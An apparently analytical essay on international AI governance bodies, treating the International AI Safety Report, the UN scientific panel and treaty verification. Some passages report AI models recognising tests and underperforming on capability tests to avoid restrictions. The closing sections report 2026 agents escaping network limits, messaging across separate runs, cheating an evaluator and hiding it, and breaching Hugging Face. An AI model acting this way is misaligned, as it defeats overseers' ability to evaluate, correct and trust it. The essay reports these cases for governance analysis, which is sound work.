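# Scientific Assessment, Model Testing and Treaty Verification as Separate Functions of International AI Bodies

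## Three functions, and how to tell which one a piece of evidence informs

International bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are organisations, some existing and many more proposed, through which governments act together on AI. In *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted 49 proposals for new ones. Many of these proposals are modelled on existing bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

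Those two precedents serve different functions, and since 2023 national institutes have taken on a third, testing AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots. A government deciding whether to back a new international body therefore needs to know if a good record in reviewing research or testing models is any reason to expect success in checking that rival states keep an agreement.

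### The functions and their neighbours

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review existing research and tell governments what researchers know, what they dispute and what remains unknown. Suppose governments want to learn whether AI models make it easier for an amateur to produce a pathogen. A panel collects the published studies, weighs their methods, and reports that four support one answer, two support the other, and nobody has run the trial that would settle the question. The panel runs no experiments of its own. Maas and Villalobos add that such a body supplies knowledge and leaves the choice of policy to others.

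Model testing, also commonly called evaluation, means giving an AI model tasks or attacking it to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. A tester might ask a model to find the flaws in two hundred pieces of software, count the successes, and then try to trick the model into answering a request its developer trained it to refuse. Testing produces new data about one model at one date. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, place this activity at the centre of the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024, none of which had regulatory powers.

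Treaty verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement, including evidence the state may want to hide. If two states agreed to cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, inspectors might visit a data centre, count the chips, compare the operator's log with the hours those chips could have run, and search for chips that the state never declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say the methods should work even against states determined to conceal a breach.

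Standard-setting, or writing the rules, comes before verification, and enforcement comes after it. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors proved that a training run stayed under a cap, someone would still have to work out whether the cap improved safety. Enforcement is what states do about a breach. The IAEA, for instance, reports apparent violations and leaves the response to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. These functions can overlap. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof hardware that would both verify and enforce a rule by blocking forbidden computing work outright. Testing institutes also set some standards, which Araujo and colleagues treat as a separate function from the institutes' evaluations.

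Model testing and treaty verification are easy to confuse because an agreement can require tests. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises the possibility that states could make a set of evaluations compulsory, in which case an international authority would need some way to confirm that each party had carried them out. Scher and Thiergart name the main difficulties as making sure the correct model is tested, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having evaluations that work. Only the last of these is a matter of testing skill in the ordinary sense.

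Baker and colleagues break the verification of AI rules into four claims: that a state's declared models were developed as it describes, that they have the properties the rules require, that its known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. Better tests help check the second claim but do little for the other three, and a state that intends to cheat will choose the method with the lowest risk of detection. If inspectors would catch a falsified test result 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time, the state will hide a data centre. Improved tests that raise the 80% to 95% would leave its risk of exposure at 20%.

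### Access, refusal, deception and acceptance

Four practical conditions separate the three functions. They matter more than the functions' names, because one kind of body may easily meet a condition that another may never meet.

| | Scientific assessment | Model testing | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the body needs access to | Published research, and sometimes unpublished company data | The model, through its ordinary interface or with its inner workings | Data centres, chips, records and staff, including any the state has not declared |
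| Who can refuse access | Nobody for published work; companies for their own data | The developer, unless it has published the model or a law compels access | The state under inspection |
| Who has reason to deceive | Governments and companies with a stake in the conclusions | A developer that wants a good result | A state that is breaking the agreement |
| Who must accept the finding | Governments with differing interests | The developer, and the government that relies on the test | The other parties, and any state whose help enforcement needs |

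Access is easiest for scientific assessment, but it is still limited. Maas and Villalobos relay an objection from Bak-Coleman and colleagues that climate scientists have rich data to work from, while companies restrict much of the data on digital technologies. A panel can review only what researchers have been able to study. In testing, the questions a tester can answer depend on the depth of access. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 2023) note that researchers can develop evaluations and practise attacks through a remote connection, but need a model's trained parameters to study its internal mechanisms. Developers of open-weight models publish those parameters, so anyone can run and test the models without permission. Verifiers cannot rely on public material in the same way. Baker and colleagues observe that looking at a country's public AI products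 would miss whatever it runs in private.

Refusing scrutiny also means something different under a treaty than in voluntary testing. In nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that a government that turns inspectors away has something to hide, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation. A company that declines a voluntary test has broken no rule and may be protecting trade secrets. States also have secrets to protect, and Ho and colleagues expect some to stay out of AI arms-control agreements, partly because they fear that inspections will give information to adversaries and partly because they fear that others will cheat undetected.

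In scientific assessment, the main threat to honesty is political pressure, and Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who represent national interests. Testers can be deceived more directly. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise a test from its prompts or the internet address it comes from and return doctored answers, though recognising tests may be hard. Scher and Thiergart plan for a well-resourced state trying to defeat the whole system. This difference in opponents is probably the widest gap between testing and verification, because a method that catches a company's wishful reporting may not work against an intelligence service.

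Test results are easier to get accepted than assessments or verification findings. If a tester shows a developer a working attack, the developer's engineers can usually repeat it that afternoon. An assessment needs the agreement of governments that want different things from it, and Ho and colleagues warn that broad representation, which gives a panel legitimacy, may make real agreement harder to reach. A verification finding has to convince states that never saw the evidence first-hand. Baker and colleagues consider this a weakness of national intelligence as a source, because third parties struggle to check it.

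### How earlier surveys divided the work

Ho and colleagues, who work at AI companies and universities, list eight functions in two groups. The research functions are conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and distributing access to it. The rulemaking functions are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Ho and colleagues assign these functions to four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build consensus, while an Advanced AI Governance Organization would both set standards and monitor compliance.

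Their table also marks which functions serve which goals, and it separates assessment from verification. For ensuring safe development and use, building consensus gets a "yes" and monitoring compliance a "maybe". For managing geopolitical risk, consensus gets a "no" and monitoring a "yes". Model testing has no column. Some of it falls under safety research, which Ho and colleagues define to include evaluating dangerous characteristics, and some under monitoring compliance, which they define as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. A reader using this table could easily classify a testing institute's record as evidence about compliance monitoring.

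Maas and Villalobos sort proposals into seven institutional models. One kind of body builds agreement among scientists, and another builds it among governments and sets norms. The other five coordinate national policies, enforce standards or bans, keep relations stable and respond to emergencies, run joint research projects, or distribute the technology's benefits. Testing is also missing from these models. Verification appears as one mechanism within the enforcement model, beside bans, export-control lists and licensing. This grouping makes sense for describing institutions, since a body with inspectors usually belongs to a regime with penalties, but it obscures where the inspectors' job ends. The IAEA is listed as an example of coordination, enforcement and distribution of benefits, so "an IAEA for AI" could mean any of the three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise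 finds that authors use nuclear models to discuss setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, implementing safeguards and verification.

Both surveys omit testing because there was little government testing to classify at the time. They date from 2023, the year Britain and the United States announced their institutes.

The United Nations came closer to a clean division. The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), has separate rows for scientific assessment, standard-setting, enforcement, and monitoring and verification, each with a guess at how long it would take to set up. The guesses are 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, 12 to 24 for standard-setting, and 36 for each of the other two. Even so, the row for scientific assessment describes a regular review of AI policies, not of research. The nearest thing to model testing is a row on classifying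 existing and upcoming models by risk, also at 6 to 12 months. That looks optimistic if developers must first agree to hand over unreleased models. The body's final report (2024) advised against dwelling on which older institution AI most resembles, and recommended asking which functions governance needs.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses "assessment" to mean evaluating AI systems, which is closer to model testing than to scientific assessment, and "verification" to mean checking any claim about a system, whether or not a treaty exists.

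### When evidence transfers

Evidence about one function informs another if it would probably have looked different had the other function been unworkable. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis false)

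Multiplying the earlier odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose an institute tests models with their developers' consent and finds flaws in nearly every one. This record does not indicate whether rival states would admit inspectors to their data centres, because the developers gave the access and no rival state was involved. The probability of the record might be 0.9 whether or not those states would admit inspectors, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. Someone who put the chance of admission at 20% beforehand should keep it at 20% afterwards, even if the institute finds flaws in a hundred more models.

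Another hypothesis is that an international team, given access, could find such flaws. If that is true, the probability of the record is again 0.9. If it is false, perhaps because finding flaws takes rare skills that such a team could not assemble, the probability is lower, say 0.3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which turns even odds into 3 to 1, or 75%. A sceptic who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, ends at 3 to 4, or about 43%.

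If the institute had found few flaws, the same figures would give a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, for the international team, and a 50% estimate would fall to 12.5%. Failure despite willing developers and open access would therefore move the estimate further than success does. It would still leave the estimate for inspection unchanged, because the ratio there is 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1.

These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about them. Replacing 0.3 with 0.6 lowers the ratio for the international team to 1.5 and the result to 60%. The finding on inspection depends less on the exact numbers, because it requires only that the two probabilities be about equal. A world in which testing goes well may also be a friendlier one, where states are somewhat readier to let inspectors in. If the record were 0.9 likely in the friendly world and 0.85 likely in the unfriendly one, the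 ratio would be about 1.06, and the 20% would become 21%.

Evidence that a state had let a rival's inspectors into a sensitive data centre would be different, because of whose cooperation produced it. If the probability of such evidence were 0.5 where states are generally willing and 0.05 where they are not, the ratio would be 10 and the 20% would rise to 71%. Readers should therefore check who gave or refused access before they consider the result. Ten successes by one team using one method share their causes, so they can't be counted as ten separate ratios of 3.

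Some evidence bears on all three functions. A public body that cannot pay enough to hire people who understand AI models will write weak reviews, run weak tests and miss evasions. Evidence about budgets and political survival also applies to all three. In the UN body's 2024 consultations, member states showed little interest in "an expensive new organization" with monitoring and enforcement powers. Such evidence may not matter equally for each function. A national testing institute has to survive a change of government in one country, whereas a verification body has to keep the support of several governments at once, including those it inspects.

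## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers and governments can manage them. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the first edition came out in January 2025. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the British government also commissioned the second. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chaired both. The report is a scientific assessment, and neither edition makes specific policy recommendations. IISD nevertheless read the second edition as recommending several layers of safeguards, when the text says only that layering is more robust.

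### Writers, reviewers and the last word

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of more than 30 people. Its lead writers, under Bengio, were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to three groups: the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations; senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose models the draft discusses can comment on it before publication.

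The writing team has full discretion over the content and takes up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", and Bengio carries "ultimate responsibility" for the text. A government that dislikes a passage can argue against it or keep its name off the report, but it cannot remove the passage. This avoids a great deal of negotiation, but it also commits governments to very little. Their nominees give only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

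### Editions and updates

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report involved 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali (2025) in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. A First Key Update followed on 15 October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November. The second full edition, which involved more than 100 experts, appeared on 3 February 2026. It has 1,451 references, according to a BISI think-tank briefing also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

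The second edition is narrower than the first, which also covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves the broader questions to other assessments, including the one by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs.

Even with updates, the report becomes outdated quickly. The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI agents complete 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, agents in early 2027, fourteen months after the cut-off, would handle tasks about four times as long as those the edition describes.

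### Which governments backed each edition

A country backs the report by nominating a panel member and letting its own name appear. The first edition carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. As late as November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) listed a panel from 30 countries plus the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The February 2026 edition lists the same three organisations and 29 countries, including China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine but not the United States. Bengio confirmed at the time that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

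It is still unclear why the United States refused to sign. It may have objected to the content or been pulling back from international commitments in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The report lost little expertise as a result, because researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other American universities still helped to write it. Ministers from Britain and India endorsed the report about as explicitly as a government can, by each contributing a foreword.

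### The evaluation gap

The International AI Safety Report states openly how weak some of its evidence is. Its main term for this weakness is the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be in real use.

Bengio and colleagues give several causes. Many benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare models, do not measure what they claim to. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, or may have trained on the test questions, and most developers do not track or disclose such contamination. Even a sound score may not reflect a change in behaviour. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe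 medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is a newer difficulty for evaluators. In the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, evaluators found passages raising the possibility that the task was a test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until the model is in use.

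Tests of hacking ability have erred in both directions, so governments cannot correct for the gap by discounting every score by some margin. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level security competition but solved no challenges in a professional one, so the easier contest overstated its ability. For some other models, outside testers reportedly added supporting software and found greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured.

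On disputed questions, the International AI Safety Report usually sets out the positions without saying how many experts hold each. Its treatment of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, is typical. It says some experts "consider such scenarios implausible", while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Sceptical and worried experts could both accept this wording, but it is less useful to a minister who wants to know which view most specialists hold.

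The same chapter does state that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require. That judgement became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. People halted the agents, so the incident does not meet the February report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. But that report also described the relevant behaviours as rudimentary and found mostly in laboratories, and by September that description was no longer reliable.

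### Whose tests the findings rest on

Much of the research that the International AI Safety Report reviews consists of tests run by others. On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems can give substantially more help than the internet alone, though they want larger studies to confirm this. A central piece of evidence is an uplift study that Anthropic published about its own models. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In Anthropic's study, participants worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a weapon, and models without the relevant safeguards helped them substantially. Earlier uplift studies had found small effects or none. A chart of models approaching or passing expert scores on related benchmarks also draws entirely on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some support comes from outside the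 companies, notably a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

The International AI Safety Report takes its results on self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto new hardware, from a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the separate steps involved. Both models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps.

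The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. Academics built most of the benchmarks that the International AI Safety Report uses to track progress, and other researchers can rerun them. The most striking figure comes from one developer, which said that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. The developer saw this in its own records, so nobody outside the company can repeat the observation.

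The International AI Safety Report discloses its dependence on research from AI companies. Its bibliography puts an asterisk beside any work that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half its authors working for one. This is useful, but it can't make up for the lack of independent testing. If a company misjudged its model or withheld a result as too sensitive, the report would probably repeat the error or omit the result. Better model testing therefore improves scientific assessment, and both get worse when a government loses access to models.

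The UK institute also runs much of the assessment's administration. The secretariat for the 2026 edition lists nine people from the institute and five from Mila, a Montreal research institute to which Bengio belongs. No lead writer, chapter lead or other member of the writing group gives the institute as an affiliation, so it contributed organisational support and published test results, not authorship. This shows directly that one national institute can test models and support a multinational assessment at the same time. The arrangement also exposes the project to British politics, because Britain commissioned the report, owns the copyright and pays many of the secretariat's staff. If the British government lost interest, the other 28 countries could have to look for a new host. It is hard to say whether another country would step in, since none has had to so far.

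### Does the record say anything about verification?

The first edition appeared within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, and the second about a year later, with two updates in between. This is good evidence that experts from many countries can assess a fast-moving technology quickly and revise their assessment every year, at least when governments do not have to approve the wording. But the sample is only two editions, both with the same chair and host, so nobody knows how well the process would survive a change of either.

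The best case for reading more into this record is that a text backed by nominees from China, the European Union and India helps meet two conditions that must hold before anyone can verify a treaty. Rival states must believe that a danger is real, and they must describe it in terms that both sides accept. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the second edition, Bengio went further, speaking as a researcher and not as chair. He said that as evidence of risk builds up, states will see that an agreement binding their rivals as well as themselves is in their own interest, as they did with nuclear weapons.

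This is a plausible account of why states might come to want an agreement. But nominating an expert is weak evidence that a government would let inspectors check one, because it doesn't require the government to open data centres or disclose secrets. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of governments willing to admit inspectors would nominate someone, and that 90% of unwilling ones would too. China's nomination then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and would raise a 20% estimate of its willingness to 21%. A refusal would have a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, and would cut the estimate from 20% to 11%. In general, when a gesture requires little of a government, declining to make it can be stronger evidence than making it. How far to lower the estimate for the United States depends on why it declined. A government that objected to a few paragraphs might still accept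 inspections, but one that was abandoning international commitments in general probably would not.

A major country's absence also harms a treaty far more than an assessment. Without the United States, the panel shrank from 33 nominating countries and organisations to 32, and the report still came out. But American developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. An agreement to limit AI development that left them out would miss most of the activity it was supposed to govern, however well its inspectors worked elsewhere.

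The report's findings matter more for verification than its success does, and they are discouraging. If an agreement required models to lack some dangerous ability, inspectors would need tests that could establish its absence. Because of the evaluation gap, they have no such tests, even when the developer cooperates. A cap on training compute avoids that problem because inspectors can check it without testing the model. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power each time it answers, which makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. Models could therefore keep becoming more capable while inspectors confirmed that developers were complying with the cap.

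## The UN scientific panel on AI, compared with the climate panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research for governments, as the International AI Safety Report does, but it reports to all 193 members of the United Nations. The British-led safety report was deliberately smaller, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought it had accomplished a great deal in a short time, but with a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the obvious model for a broader body. The AI panel has a similar purpose, but unlike the IPCC, it does not need governments to approve its text, which affects how fast it can work, how independent it is, and how much its findings commit anyone to.

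### The mandate

The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. The panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must submit one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report to the Assembly each year and can add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

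The resolution does not authorize the panel to test models, demand data from companies or governments, or conduct inspections. The closest provision allows members to consult outside experts informally. Candidates for the panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require disclosure from AI developers or anyone else.

The Assembly also confined the panel to non-military matters. In its first report, the panel took this to exclude malicious uses of chemical and biological technology wherever they involve the military domain. This limit makes the panel of little use for planning treaty verification, because rival states would probably most want to check military systems, and the panel cannot review the research on them.

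The panel's funding and future are uncertain. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, have given money or in-kind support, and the secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without them. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

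The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The same resolution created the Dialogue, which lasts at most two days. Its co-chairs summarize each meeting, so delegates do not have to negotiate a text. However, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The first Dialogue was set for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, and the second is listed for May 2027 in New York on the panel's page for its *Preliminary Report*.

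### The appointments and the American objection

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended a list with no UN employees and no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The Assembly then had to appoint the whole list.

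The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the United States forced a vote on an unrelated text that morning but not on this one. Six months later, the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's members. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to keep to its core missions. The Inquirer reported that the American delegation also said AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel had not yet published anything, so the objection was to the institution rather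 than its science.

Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its representative said Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel anyway, as do two Chinese members. A government that opposes a scientific assessment cannot easily keep its scientists out of it, which is partly why assessments are comparatively easy to set up. Supporting one also requires little of a government. The 117 governments that voted yes promised no money, data or access, and another 72 members of the Assembly recorded no position. A yes vote, like a nomination to the International AI Safety Report's panel, is therefore almost no evidence that a government would admit inspectors.

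### How the climate panel works

Governments are involved at nearly every stage of an IPCC report:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, who draft an outline. The member governments then agree the outline in a plenary meeting.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors review published research and write a first draft, on which outside experts comment.
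4. Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on an early version of the summary for policymakers. The authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they have.
5. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary.
6. Delegates meet, usually for a week or two, and go through the summary line by line until no government objects to any sentence. Authors attend and can resist wording that the underlying chapters do not support.
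7. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

The climate panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 works and dealt with about 78,000 comments. The AI panel's first report has 386 references.

Line-by-line approval gives governments power over what most officials will read. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates approving the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The underlying report kept the analysis, so the governments made the science less prominent without changing it.

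In return, a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence later. But approval commits a government only to the wording, and sometimes not for long. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's summary of its report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have welcomed the report. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC.

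### Would government approval improve the AI panel?

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, makes the case for closer ties to governments. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council, argues in it that a scientific panel needs both legitimacy with governments and scientific credibility, and that the two can conflict. Governments have to see that the panel listens to their priorities and reflects their circumstances, but it must also be able to report evidence they dislike. Too much government involvement damages credibility, while complete isolation makes the findings irrelevant to policy. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity manage this tension by giving governments and scientists separate, clearly defined roles.

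The AI panel has fewer such arrangements. Oweke, an informed but not neutral source who had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, recounts that developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could agree only on a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its rules, whereas a plenary of all member governments sets the IPCC's rules. At the February 2026 vote, the British representative urged the AI panel's members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the result.

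Independence from governments does not guarantee independence from companies or UN agencies. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Governments had also tried to keep rivalry between UN agencies out of the panel, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from several other agencies. To protect the text, editors and drafters report to the panel on content.

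Critics of proposals for more government involvement usually object that approval is slow and political. Both objections are fair, though not equally strong. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, six years would bring about ten doublings, so by the time a report came out, the newest agents would be handling tasks about a thousand times as long as when work on it began. But the final approval session takes only a week or two. Most of the cycle is spent on outlines, nominations, drafts and reviews, and a panel could shorten those and still ask governments to approve ten pages every summer.

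The serious complaint is political. The IPCC works by consensus, so a single determined government can hold up a sentence. Throughout 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree even on when the next set of climate reports should be due. The General Assembly appointed the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition. Under a consensus rule, the same opposition could have blocked the panel's summary. A rule that let the US government veto the text would be hard to defend, because the leading American companies are among the main subjects of any honest report on AI.

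A less demanding option is to let governments comment on drafts without letting them block findings. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain organised with 29 countries, already does this through its government-nominated advisory panel. Resolution 79/325 provides for no formal government review of the UN panel's drafts, only twice-yearly exchanges in which the co-chairs hear the Assembly's views. This leaves the UN's own panel with less government involvement than the report has. A comment stage would probably add a few weeks, but readers would at least know which governments had seen a finding and not objected.

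### What the July 2026 report found about evidence

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members describe the report as a broad consensus that no individual is expected to endorse in full.

The panel's members worry more about who produces model test results than about any one result. Companies largely design the safety tests they run on their own models, and government experts mostly receive whatever data the developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they will restrict a model, with no outside check. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which are independently assessed, and concludes that assurance about AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

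The remedies also depend on access. One promising method is to train a separate program to read a model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can apply it to a closed model only if the developer lets them see that activity. The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, because a model that behaves well alone may behave differently when it has a browser and a password. Such tests require still more cooperation from the developer.

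Many countries could not use even perfect access, because most governments, including those of advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the field. The evidence also comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. The panel gives an example from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A machine translation meant to inform patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics used the word for insecticides instead. A broader panel has a better chance of finding such failures than the International AI Safety Report, which narrowed its second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

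Governments should not count the UN panel's assessment and the International AI Safety Report as independent confirmation of each other. The panel cites the earlier report for its point about developer goodwill and for the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the panel. If the earlier report was wrong on these points, the panel's assessment probably repeats the mistake.

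Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the secretariat, blurred the panel's role when he described the realities in the report as "independently verified" in a United Nations press release. The panel had reviewed published findings without rerunning any tests or auditing any companies. Elsewhere in the report, the panel uses "AI verification" to mean checking whether a system works as intended, which is unrelated to treaty verification.

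The panel also stretched its instruction not to prescribe policy. Its members wrote that agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own towards a goal, "demands action", that legal incentives for safer systems "are needed", and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for talks between developers and states. These views may be sensible, but they are effectively recommendations. Delegates reviewing the text line by line, as they do at the IPCC, would probably have struck out at least one of them, which is a point in favour of the IPCC's procedure.

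### The dispute over the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to generate outputs. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored the second in 2024. The UN panel's definition has neither phrase and omits objectives altogether. Salvaggio argues that this makes AI seem to have no makers, and that laws based on the definition could leave out the people responsible for AI.

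Salvaggio's textual comparison is accurate, and official definitions do get reused, as much of the OECD's 2023 wording was in the EU's law. But the rest of the report is more direct about developers than the definition is. The panel devotes a section to the few private firms that build frontier models and says that these firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio quotes another passage, which attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but treats it as an exception. The article's link between the definition and Bengio's warnings about existential risk is harder to accept, because 40 people signed the report and the OECD had made the most important deletion three years earlier. Still, a definition that mentioned developers would have been better, and it would have added only one clause.

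### The breach of Hugging Face

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's first thematic brief, made the same argument in September, drawing on real events at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

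OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI later said the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

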